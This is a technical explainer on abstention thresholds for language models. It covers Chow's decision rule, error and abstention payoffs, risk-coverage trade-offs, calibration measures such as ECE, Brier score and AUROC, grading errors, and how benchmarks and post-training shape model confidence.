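# When a language model should decline to answer: abstention thresholds and miscalibrated confidence

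## The decision to answer or abstain

A language model can decline to answer a factual question, for example by replying "I don't know". Researchers call this abstention, and a model that may abstain needs a rule for when to do so. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, includes a question about the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. Suppose a model has a figure with a 60% chance of being right. Should it give that figure or abstain?

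Whether a model should answer depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being correct, a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, perhaps because someone will act on it, answering earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. The threshold is the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. It is 50% with a 1-point penalty and 75% with a 3-point penalty. Both values follow from a general rule that C. K. Chow formalised in 1970.

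The 60% can be read as the share of questions the model gets right among all those on which it has evidence this good. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that any given answer is either right or wrong, but that a predictor with limited information can still be uncertain about it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) also uses a different quantity, the share of correct answers when a model answers the same question many times with some randomness. The two quantities can differ. A model that has firmly learned a wrong figure for coal coke will give it every time, so its share of correct answers to that question is zero, even though nothing in the model's information indicates that it will always get the question wrong.

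Research on abstention thresholds mostly uses short factual questions and mathematics problems with reference answers, because someone has to be able to check the answer. A long response with a dozen vague claims has no single probability of being correct. Even short answers can be hard to grade. Jackson and colleagues count "25" as partly correct for coal coke, and Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, warn that matching against a list of accepted wordings can mark a correct answer wrong if its wording is not on the list.

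### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk describe a threshold's effect over a set of questions. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, plot one against the other as a risk-coverage curve. The curve usually shows a trade-off, in which a system can lower its selective risk by answering fewer questions.

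OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that o4-mini abstained on 1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test with the coal coke question, shows a similar contrast between two much stronger models.

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
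|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 99% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | about 59% | about 4.5% | about 63% | about 7% |

The figures in the last two rows had to be calculated, and their coverage excludes partly correct answers. The test's net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% correct and a net score of 46, must have been wrong on 22%. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon follow from its net score of 54 and its "hallucination rate" of 11%. That rate divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, so it differs from selective risk, though it is easily mistaken for it. For Claude Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate would be 22 out of 32,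 or 69%, while the selective risk is 24%.

Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59 if only correct answers count, but loses by 54 to 46 if each wrong answer cancels a correct one. Neither comparison is more objective, since each assumes how bad a wrong answer is.

Two models also differ in what they know, so the trade-off is easier to see within a single model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports results for Qwen-7B, a small open model, on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. When the model's answers were ranked by a score and only the top 80% were kept, 37.5% of those were wrong. Keeping only the top half lowered the error rate to 25.7%.

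### Confidence scores

Systems can't directly observe the probability that a model's answer is correct, so they use a confidence score instead. One such score, token probability, multiplies or averages the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when it is shown its own proposed answer and asked whether that answer is true or false. Stated confidence is simpler: *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) prompts the model for a number from 0 to 100 and divides it by 100. Agreement among samples is the share of matching answers when the model answers the same question several times. Each score has many variants, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 of them.

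All of these scores can mislead. Token probability depends on wording as well as truth, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability although both are right. Damani and colleagues found that when models reason at length before answering, they have already settled on an answer by the time they write it, so its tokens come out nearly certain. Agreement among samples does not reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently. Studies reach different conclusions about which score works best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the best score can change with how the comparison is measured, even for identical answers.

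### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | score = s) = s for every value of s.

Ranking, unlike calibration, concerns only whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a score no better than chance. A model that is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. If a model with good scores has each of them halved, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but no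 score can exceed 0.5, so a rule of answering only above 0.75 would withhold every answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training for correctness alone, the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 and an average gap of 0.36 between confidence and the share correct. They trained a second copy with an added reward for accurate stated confidence, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 and a gap of 0.03. The first model's token probabilities therefore ranked answers slightly better but were far less accurate as estimates of the chance of being correct. That model was right 63% of the time, so if the whole gap was overconfidence, its confidence averaged about 99%, and a 75% threshold would have withheld almost no answers.

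How well a confidence score ranks answers determines how good the trade-off between coverage and risk can be, and its calibration determines where on that trade-off a given threshold falls. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* shows the effect of ranking alone by comparing two scores for the same Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. If at most 10% of the answers given may be wrong, the system can answer 0.9% of the questions with average token log-likelihood and 46.3% with self-verification, in which the model checks its own answers. On TruthfulQA, however, self-verification did worse than summed log-likelihood. Rescaling the scores can repair poor calibration, but a rescaling that keeps their order doesn't change the ranking.

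### Where the threshold sits

A threshold can sit in a rule outside the model, in the trained model itself, or in the prompt.

A rule outside the model can decide whether to answer by comparing a confidence score with a cutoff. Terven and colleagues have Qwen3-14B write an answer, then convert its P(True) score into a calibrated probability. The system returns the answer if that probability exceeds the requested threshold and "IDK" otherwise. The threshold is a single number that is easy to change, but whether the system abstains on the right questions depends on the score.

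Training can instead build the decision into the model, which then answers or abstains without reporting a number. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, describe an earlier method, TruthRL, that deducts one point for each error and so aims at a threshold of 50%. A fixed penalty fits only one level of risk, so a user with other needs generally has to retrain the model or choose a different one. He, He and colleagues put the threshold in the prompt, where each user can set it, and train a single model to follow it. Other researchers state the scoring rule in the prompt and leave the model to work out the threshold.

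### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Putting a threshold into the model usually involves reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a program scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. When the program scores a response by checking its final answer, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used to train a well-known reasoning model. For each question the model writes a group of 16 responses, and each response i gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each:

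Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes responses with rewards above their group's mean more likely, because their advantage is positive, and makes those below it less likely. Two further terms limit the size of each update and keep the model close to a reference version. Dividing by the standard deviation, called group normalisation, can interfere with thresholds, but the comparison with the mean is enough to show whether training makes abstention more or less likely.

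Suppose that of 16 responses to the coal coke question, 4 are correct, 9 are wrong and 3 are abstentions. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the group mean is 0.25. Correct answers score 0.75 above the mean, while wrong answers and abstentions both score 0.25 below it, so the update discourages both equally. If each wrong answer instead scores −1, the mean falls to (4 − 9)/16, or about −0.31, and abstentions are now above it. The update then makes abstentions more likely, as the designer intended, because the model got fewer than half of its attempts right. With 12 correct answers, 1 wrong answer and 3 abstentions under the same penalty, the mean would be about 0.69 and the update would discourage abstaining.

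*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when every response in a group receives the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the update, however many of the responses are wrong. Under the usual reward, this includes every question the model never answers correctly. Training on these questions therefore does nothing to encourage abstaining, even though they are where it would help most.

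### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, and an abstention scores 0. Any p above zero therefore favours answering, so the threshold is zero. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. Guessing "September 10" gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while admitting ignorance gives it no chance.

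In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They also examined ten evaluations that feature on influential leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no reward for abstaining in MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval or GSM8K either, and adds that some benchmarks are also used as training data, in which case training directly reinforces answering over abstaining.

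Such grading can also rank models in the wrong order. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA themselves, o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini on accuracy by 20.6% to 16.0%, but it answered 76.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini had trailed because it was more willing to abstain. When they said in the prompt that abstaining would earn no points, it abstained on only 1.5% of the questions and led by 21.8% to 20.2%.

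The evidence that accuracy-only rewards worsen calibration during training is more mixed. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, training for correctness alone widened the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.40 to 0.46 on six datasets not used in training. On HotpotQA, which was used in training, the gap narrowed from 0.53 to 0.37. But accuracy there also rose from about 40% to 63%, which narrows the gap for an overconfident model even if its stated confidence stays the same.

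Some graders now use a threshold above zero. The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50%. When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The leading score is now 54. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, also includes it in a broader index of model ability. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a weight of 10% for accuracy on these questions and 5% for a low hallucination rate.

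## Working out the threshold from the costs of error and abstention

A threshold follows from three payoffs: r_c for a correct answer, r_w for a wrong answer and r_a for an abstention. Let q be the true probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering has an expected score of q × r_c + (1 − q) × r_w, while abstaining always earns r_a. The model should therefore answer when

q × r_c + (1 − q) × r_w > r_a

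Collecting the terms in q and dividing by r_c − r_w, which is positive because a correct answer is worth more than a wrong one, gives

q > (r_a − r_w) / (r_c − r_w)

The threshold is t = (r_a − r_w) / (r_c − r_w), where r_c, r_w and r_a are the payoffs for a correct answer, a wrong answer and abstaining. The numerator is how much better abstaining is than answering wrongly, and the denominator is how much better a correct answer is than a wrong one. With payoffs of 1, −3 and 0, t is 3/4. Equivalently, the model should answer when its odds of being right exceed (r_a − r_w) / (r_c − r_a), which is 3 to 1 for these payoffs.

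This is Chow's rule, which comes from work on machines that recognise printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to these machines' errors, correct recognitions and "rejections", the older word for abstentions. The rule treats each question separately, but it also maximises the average score over a whole set. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, notes that this follows almost immediately, because the total is a sum of the scores for each question and each decision affects only its own question's score.

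The expected gain from answering instead of abstaining is (r_c − r_w) × (q − t), so a wrong decision near the threshold loses little. Under a 3-point penalty, a model that answers at q = 0.7, just below the threshold, loses 0.2 points on average. At q = 0.3 it loses 1.8. Well away from the threshold, the exact value of q doesn't affect the decision. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give an example in which the threshold is 0.8 and probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same choice.

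### Payoffs and the thresholds they imply

Research on classifiers usually works with losses instead of rewards. In the standard version, which Charoenphakdee and colleagues use, the loss is 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one and c for a rejection. The classifier should reject when its most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. The formula above gives the same threshold, since the payoffs are 0, −1 and −c, and (−c + 1) / (0 + 1) = 1 − c.

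Most of that research assumes that c is below 0.5, which puts the threshold above 50%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues consider this suitable when the aim is to avoid harmful mistakes. The derivation doesn't require this assumption, though, and a tool for suggesting half-remembered film titles could reasonably answer at 30% confidence.

| Payoffs (correct, wrong, abstain) | Threshold | Description |
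|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Ordinary accuracy |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0.5 | Net score, as in AA-Omniscience |
| 1, −3, 0 | 0.75 | 3-point error penalty |
| 1, −λ, 0 | λ / (1 + λ) | Any error penalty λ |
| 1, 0, t | t | Partial credit for abstaining |
| 1 − t, −t, 0 | t | Payoffs that both depend on the threshold |
| 0, −1, −c | 1 − c | Classical rejection cost |

An error penalty and a credit for abstaining are thus interchangeable as incentives. Kalai and colleagues chose the credit for their experiments because it shows people the threshold directly. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, answering gives a higher expected score when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. They also note that OpenAI's published specification for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking implies only that the threshold is between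 0 and 1.

### Why a utility needs its scale

Adding the same constant to all three payoffs does not change the threshold, because the constant cancels in both differences. Multiplying all three by the same positive number does not change it either, because the number cancels in the ratio. Both changes do alter the utility, which is the average score per question.

Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30, with a threshold of 75%. Its average utility per question is 0.30 with payoffs of 1, −3 and 0 for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and 0.075 with payoffs of 0.25, −0.75 and 0. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 0.75 it is 0.825, which looks high, but always abstaining would earn 0.75. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, converts between the scales with R = t + (1 − t) × U, where t is the threshold, U is the utility under an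 error penalty and R is the utility under a credit for abstaining. In Moon's tests of small open models at a threshold of 75%, the best model had a U of −0.23. The equivalent R is about 0.69, which may look respectable but is less than the 0.75 the model would have earned by never answering.

The scale matters even more when someone averages over several thresholds. Consider two invented systems:

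- System A gets 70% right and 30% wrong at a threshold of 50%, and abstains on everything at 90%. Under error penalties of 1 and 9 points, its utilities are 0.40 and 0, which average 0.20.
- System B gets 60% right and 40% wrong at a threshold of 50%. At 90% it gets 39% right and 1% wrong and otherwise abstains. Its utilities are 0.20 and 0.30, which average 0.25.

System B scores higher. With payoffs of 1 − t, −t and 0, however, each utility is multiplied by 1 − t, and System A scores higher, 0.10 to 0.065. Terven and colleagues use these payoffs and average the utilities over thresholds of 65% and 85%, so their averages give the higher threshold less weight than averages under error penalties would.

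On their scale, utility equals coverage × (accuracy − t), where accuracy is the share of correct answers among those given. A system therefore beats always abstaining only if its accuracy exceeds the threshold. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, about 76% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were right, compared with about 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's. If both models' responses stayed the same, Claude Fable 5.1 would barely beat always abstaining at a threshold of 75% and fall far below it at 90%, while Gemini 4 Carbon would stay above it at both. As the error penalty rises, Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes Claude Fable 5.1 at about 0.51 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 34%.

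### Limits on risk or coverage instead of a cost

Someone who can't quantify the harm of an abstention can set a limit instead. They can cap the selective risk and answer as many questions as possible within the cap, or require a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls the cap on risk "bounded-improvement" and the coverage requirement "bounded-abstention". Pietraszek used both names in 2005 in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*.

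In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that these limits lead to the same kind of rule as a cost does, which is to answer when the probability of error is below some cutoff and abstain when it is above. This is because if a system gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right and withholds one with an 80% chance, swapping them lowers the risk without changing coverage. The best system therefore answers the questions it is most likely to get right, down to some cutoff, and abstains on the rest.

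A cost determines the threshold directly. With a limit on risk or coverage, the threshold is harder to find because it depends on how q varies across all the questions, so in practice people estimate it from data. A limit can also require a random choice at the threshold. Suppose half of all questions have q = 0.9, the other half have q = 0.6, and 80% of the answers given must be correct. The best system answers every question in the 0.9 group and a random half of the 0.6 group, for a coverage of 75%. Under a cost, no random choice is necessary because answering and abstaining score the same at the threshold.

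The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a limit requires less information. Franc and colleagues show that any score that ranks the questions correctly is enough to build the best rule, provided that the cutoff is adjusted to the score. A threshold derived from costs works directly only on a calibrated score.

Researchers disagree about whether a cost of abstaining or a target rejection rate is easier to specify. Franc and colleagues argue that a cost is hard to set when errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as injuries and staff hours. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, consider a cost easier to supply than a rejection rate in many real settings. The answer probably depends on the organisation. A company that pays people to handle every withheld answer knows what an abstention costs, while a clinic whose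 doctors can review only 40 cases a day has a coverage requirement imposed by that limit.

### A threshold is not an accuracy target

With a threshold of 75%, the system gives only answers that are at least 75% likely to be correct. Most are more reliable than that minimum, so overall accuracy is higher than 75%. If q, the probability that an answer is correct, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the answers given have q between 0.75 and 1, and on average 87.5% of them are correct. With the same spread, a threshold of 50% is enough for 75% accuracy, because values between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75.

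Under a 3-point penalty, a model with a 75% threshold answers a quarter of the questions and scores 0.125 points per question. With a 50% threshold, it answers half of them and meets the 75% accuracy target exactly, but scores zero, the same as if it always abstained. It loses as many points on the questions with q between 0.5 and 0.75 as it gains on the more certain ones.

A system can meet an accuracy target without ever abstaining, even when some of its answers are probably wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 questions have q = 0.95 and the last 20 have q = 0.3. A system that answers all of them is right 82% of the time, so it meets a 75% target, though each of its answers to the last 20 is probably wrong. Franc and colleagues prove in general that when a system maximises coverage under a cap on selective risk, the error probability at which it stops answering is never lower than the cap. Its threshold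 for q is therefore never higher than its accuracy target.

A threshold and a limit also behave differently when the questions change. With q spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 75%, a coverage of 25% and a selective risk of 12.5% all describe the same system. Now suppose harder questions arrive, with q spread evenly between 0 and 0.8:

| What the operator holds fixed | Lowest q answered | Coverage | Accuracy of answers |
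|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 75% | 0.75 | 6.25% | 77.5% |
| Minimum coverage of 25% | 0.60 | 25% | 70% |
| Maximum selective risk of 12.5% | none | 0% | – |

The fixed threshold is still the right choice if the costs have not changed. The coverage requirement forces the system to give answers that lose points on average, and the cap on risk stops it from answering, including on questions where an answer would still gain points on average.

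### Choosing the costs

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose stating the costs in dollars. The price of an error is what the organisation deploying the model would pay to avoid one, and the price of an abstention is defined in the same way. If a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs E and an abstention costs A, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 1 − A/E. (Zellinger and Thomson also price computing and waiting time, which this formula leaves out.)

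Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of an error in medical diagnosis. A doctor faces a malpractice claim about once every 13.5 years and makes roughly 100,000 diagnoses in that time. About 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong, and two thirds of claims arise from a genuine error. About 1 error in 1,500 therefore leads to a claim, and at $500,000 per claim, an error costs about $333. Elsewhere in the same passage, they put the cost at about $1,000.

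If passing a case to a doctor cost $50, pricing a misdiagnosis at $333 would give a threshold of 85%, and pricing it at $1,000 would give 95%. With q spread evenly from 0 to 1, the higher price would cut coverage from 15% to 5%. A larger problem is that the estimate counts only what the hospital pays in claims. Most misdiagnosed patients never sue, so the estimate leaves out their harm. Whoever sets the costs decides whose losses to count, and including these patients' losses would raise the threshold.

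Getting the costs moderately wrong does limited damage. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 3 points, using a threshold of 65% or 85% instead of 75% lowers the utility from 0.125 to 0.105. Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating the best choice for a range of prices, and report that the best model often stays the same over a wide range.

When the penalty for an error is uncertain, the average penalty determines the threshold, because the expected score is linear in the penalty. If the penalty is equally likely to be 1 point or 9 points, the average is 5 points and the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. Averaging the thresholds for the two penalties, 50% and 90%, would give 70%, which is too low.

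Costs also differ from question to question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. Cheng and colleagues write the rejection cost as c(x), a function of the input x, which makes the threshold 1 − c(x). Suppose half of a service's questions are about acronyms, with a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, and half are about elevators, with a penalty of 9. If q is spread evenly in both groups, separate thresholds of 50% and 90% earn 0.15 points per question. The best single threshold, 83%, earns about 0.083, because it withholds many acronym answers worth giving and lets through some elevator answers that are too risky. Using separate thresholds requires someone, or the model, to recognise which kind of question has arrived.

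Errors on the same question can also differ in severity. Overstating an elevator's capacity is more dangerous than understating it, so the probability of being correct is no longer enough to decide whether to answer. Soen gives the general form of Chow's rule for this case: abstain when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the cost of abstaining. The loss can be any function of the answer given and the truth, so it can be small for a near miss, such as "25" for the coal coke question.

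### What the rule assumes

Adding up expected scores treats the harm from each error as independent of the others, so ten wrong answers do ten times as much harm as one. That is reasonable for a benchmark but less so for a product that people abandon after its second error. There, the harm from the next error depends on how many came before it, and a fixed threshold is only an approximation.

The rule also takes q as given. Chow's 1957 paper assumed that the designer knew the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise, and could calculate the probabilities from them. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, observe that some theoretical work, including Chow's, takes confidence scores as given, whereas in practice people have to derive them from the predictor. They also distinguish ambiguous inputs, where the evidence supports several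 answers, from novel inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. Both kinds lower the true q, but a confidence score that falls for ambiguous inputs may stay high for novel ones.

Terven and colleagues likewise point out that a scoring rule gives a language model an incentive to answer only above the threshold, but doesn't ensure that the model's confidence matches its probability of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 90% will answer under a 3-point penalty and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer, even if it applies Chow's rule correctly.

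## Measuring whether a model's confidence can be trusted

Checking for such a gap takes a set of questions with known answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions like those the system will face, have the model answer all of them, and record a confidence score for each answer. The prompt should rule out abstaining, as Moon's does, because nobody can grade an answer that the model withholds.
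2. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
3. Group the answers by score and plot the share of correct answers in each group. This is the calibration curve.
4. Look hardest at the scores around the intended threshold, and collect more answers there if necessary.

Small groups of answers give imprecise estimates of accuracy. If 75 of 100 answers in a group are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true share could plausibly be 70% or 80%. With 400 answers, the margin is about 4 points. If a model gives most of its answers a confidence score above 95%, a test of 1,000 questions may leave only a few dozen answers near a 75% threshold.

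### Three measures and what they miss

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of the curve. It sorts the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Because ECE is an average, it can be small even when the curve is badly wrong near the threshold. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to 900 answers, and 95% of them are right. It assigns 80% confidence to another 100, but only half of those are right. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which looks good. But with a 75% threshold and a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, the system gives those 100 answers and loses an average of 1 point on each.

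ECE can also favour a useless score over a useful one. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, compare two scores for a model that is right half the time. The first gives every answer 0.5, so it can't rank them, but its ECE is zero. The second gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one, and its ECE is 0.25. Applied to the second score, a threshold of 50% withholds only the wrong answers and a threshold of 90% withholds all of them, but the ECE is the same in both cases. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

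The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score sᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

A model gets the lowest expected Brier score by reporting its true probability of being right, but the measure mixes calibration with ranking. If a share c of the answers given with confidence s are correct, their average Brier score is (s − c)² + c(1 − c). The first term is miscalibration. The second is smallest when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, recalibrating P(True) lowered the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 while AUROC stayed at 0.779, so the whole gain came from calibration. A separately trained scorer reached 0.161 without recalibration, but it also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852, which the Brier score alone would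 not show.

The Brier score also covers every possible threshold, whereas a system typically uses one. Suppose that at threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer earns −t, and abstaining earns 0. The Brier score then equals the model's accuracy when it answers everything, minus twice its utility averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A better Brier score may therefore reflect better decisions at a threshold of 10%, which don't help a system that uses a threshold of 75%.

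AUROC, the measure of ranking, is

AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ × P(s_right = s_wrong)

where s_right and s_wrong are the scores of a random right answer and a random wrong one. Besides ignoring calibration, it can mislead even as a measure of ranking. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are right, and that a score puts 40 of the wrong ones at the bottom but mixes the other 10 at random with the right ones. The AUROC is 0.9. Yet the top 60 answers are only 83% accurate, and no stricter cutoff would be expected to improve on that.

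A more direct test is to apply the intended threshold and calculate the utility of the resulting decisions. Subramani and colleagues propose a version of this utility that runs from 0, if every decision is wrong, to 1, if every decision is right. This measure also needs careful interpretation. The confidence score that leads to every answer being withheld at a 90% threshold gets 0.9 on this scale, because half of those answers were wrong and the measure gives most of the weight to the decisions to withhold them.

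### Grading errors

All of these measures depend on how answers are graded, and exact matching against a list of accepted wordings rejects some correct answers. Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 responses, with labels suggested by ChatGPT. Exact matching had marked 62 of them wrong, but the reviewer judged 40 of those correct. The reviewer agreed with all 64 it had marked correct. The sample was not representative, so these counts don't give an overall error rate, but all the mistakes found were correct answers marked wrong.

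A grader that rejects correct answers makes a model look overconfident. If it rejects 10% of them, a group of answers that is 80% correct appears to be 72% correct, which is below a 75% threshold. The distortion is largest where the model is most accurate. No group can appear more than 90% correct, so even a model that made no mistakes would seem to miss a 95% threshold. Grading errors may also make a confidence score look more useful than it is. Unusual wording lowers an answer's token probability and makes an exact match less likely, so token probability can seem to predict mistakes when it only reflects wording.

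A language model usually grades responses better than a matching rule. On 240 randomly chosen responses, Moon's matching rule agreed with carefully checked labels 83.8% of the time, and a Qwen3-30B grader 97.1%. These figures include judging whether a response was an abstention. Even a 3% grading error rate matters at a threshold of 95%, where only 5% of borderline answers are wrong. A sensible precaution is to hand-check some answers near the threshold that the grader marked wrong.

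### Calibration of recent models

Measurements from 2026 show that the same model can be well calibrated on some questions and badly calibrated on others.

| Model | Task | Mean stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Reading charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading charts | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open mathematical conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

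The first three rows come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) and rest on only 34 underlying questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same average stated confidence, although Gemini made over five times as many mistakes. The last row comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), in which the model picked 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its Brier score was 0.351. A forecast of 10.3% on every problem would have scored about 0.09.

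Difficulty seems to explain much of the variation. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85 for ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. But difficulty does not always produce overconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question and shared the best Brier score, 0.103, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence.

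Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse on the questions in *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. It reported a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. A good result on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a system will do on different questions. Newer models, whose calibration may differ, have also replaced most of those tested.

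### How post-training changes calibration

Some of the overconfidence comes from post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Moon compared four open families of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after supervised tuning on example responses, and again after preference optimisation on pairs of responses with one marked as better. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) rose in all four families, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

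Temperature scaling removed most of the difference. This method divides the model's raw outputs for the options by a single number, the temperature, chosen to fit the observed results. For OLMo 3, one of the four families, the best temperature rose from 2.19 before preference optimisation to 3.57 after it. On a question with two options, the lower temperature would reduce a probability of 99% to 89%, and the higher one would reduce it to 78%. After scaling, ECE differed between the two stages by at most 0.015 in any family, and AUROC by at most 0.016. Preference optimisation seems to have made the probabilities more extreme without much affecting their order. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that a single temperature largely corrected the calibration of a model trained on human feedback.

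Moon's comparison is observational, and three of the families used closely related preference data. Other confidence scores changed differently. In SmolLM3, the share of stated confidences at or above 90% fell from 45% to 20% with preference optimisation, then rose to 64% in the released model. Calibration measured at one training stage, or with one confidence score, may not hold for another.

Reinforcement learning can create overconfidence through group normalisation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect in a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, which should encourage accurate probabilities. Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, nevertheless produced an expected calibration error (ECE)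 of 0.29. Without that division, ECE was 0.04 and accuracy was about the same.

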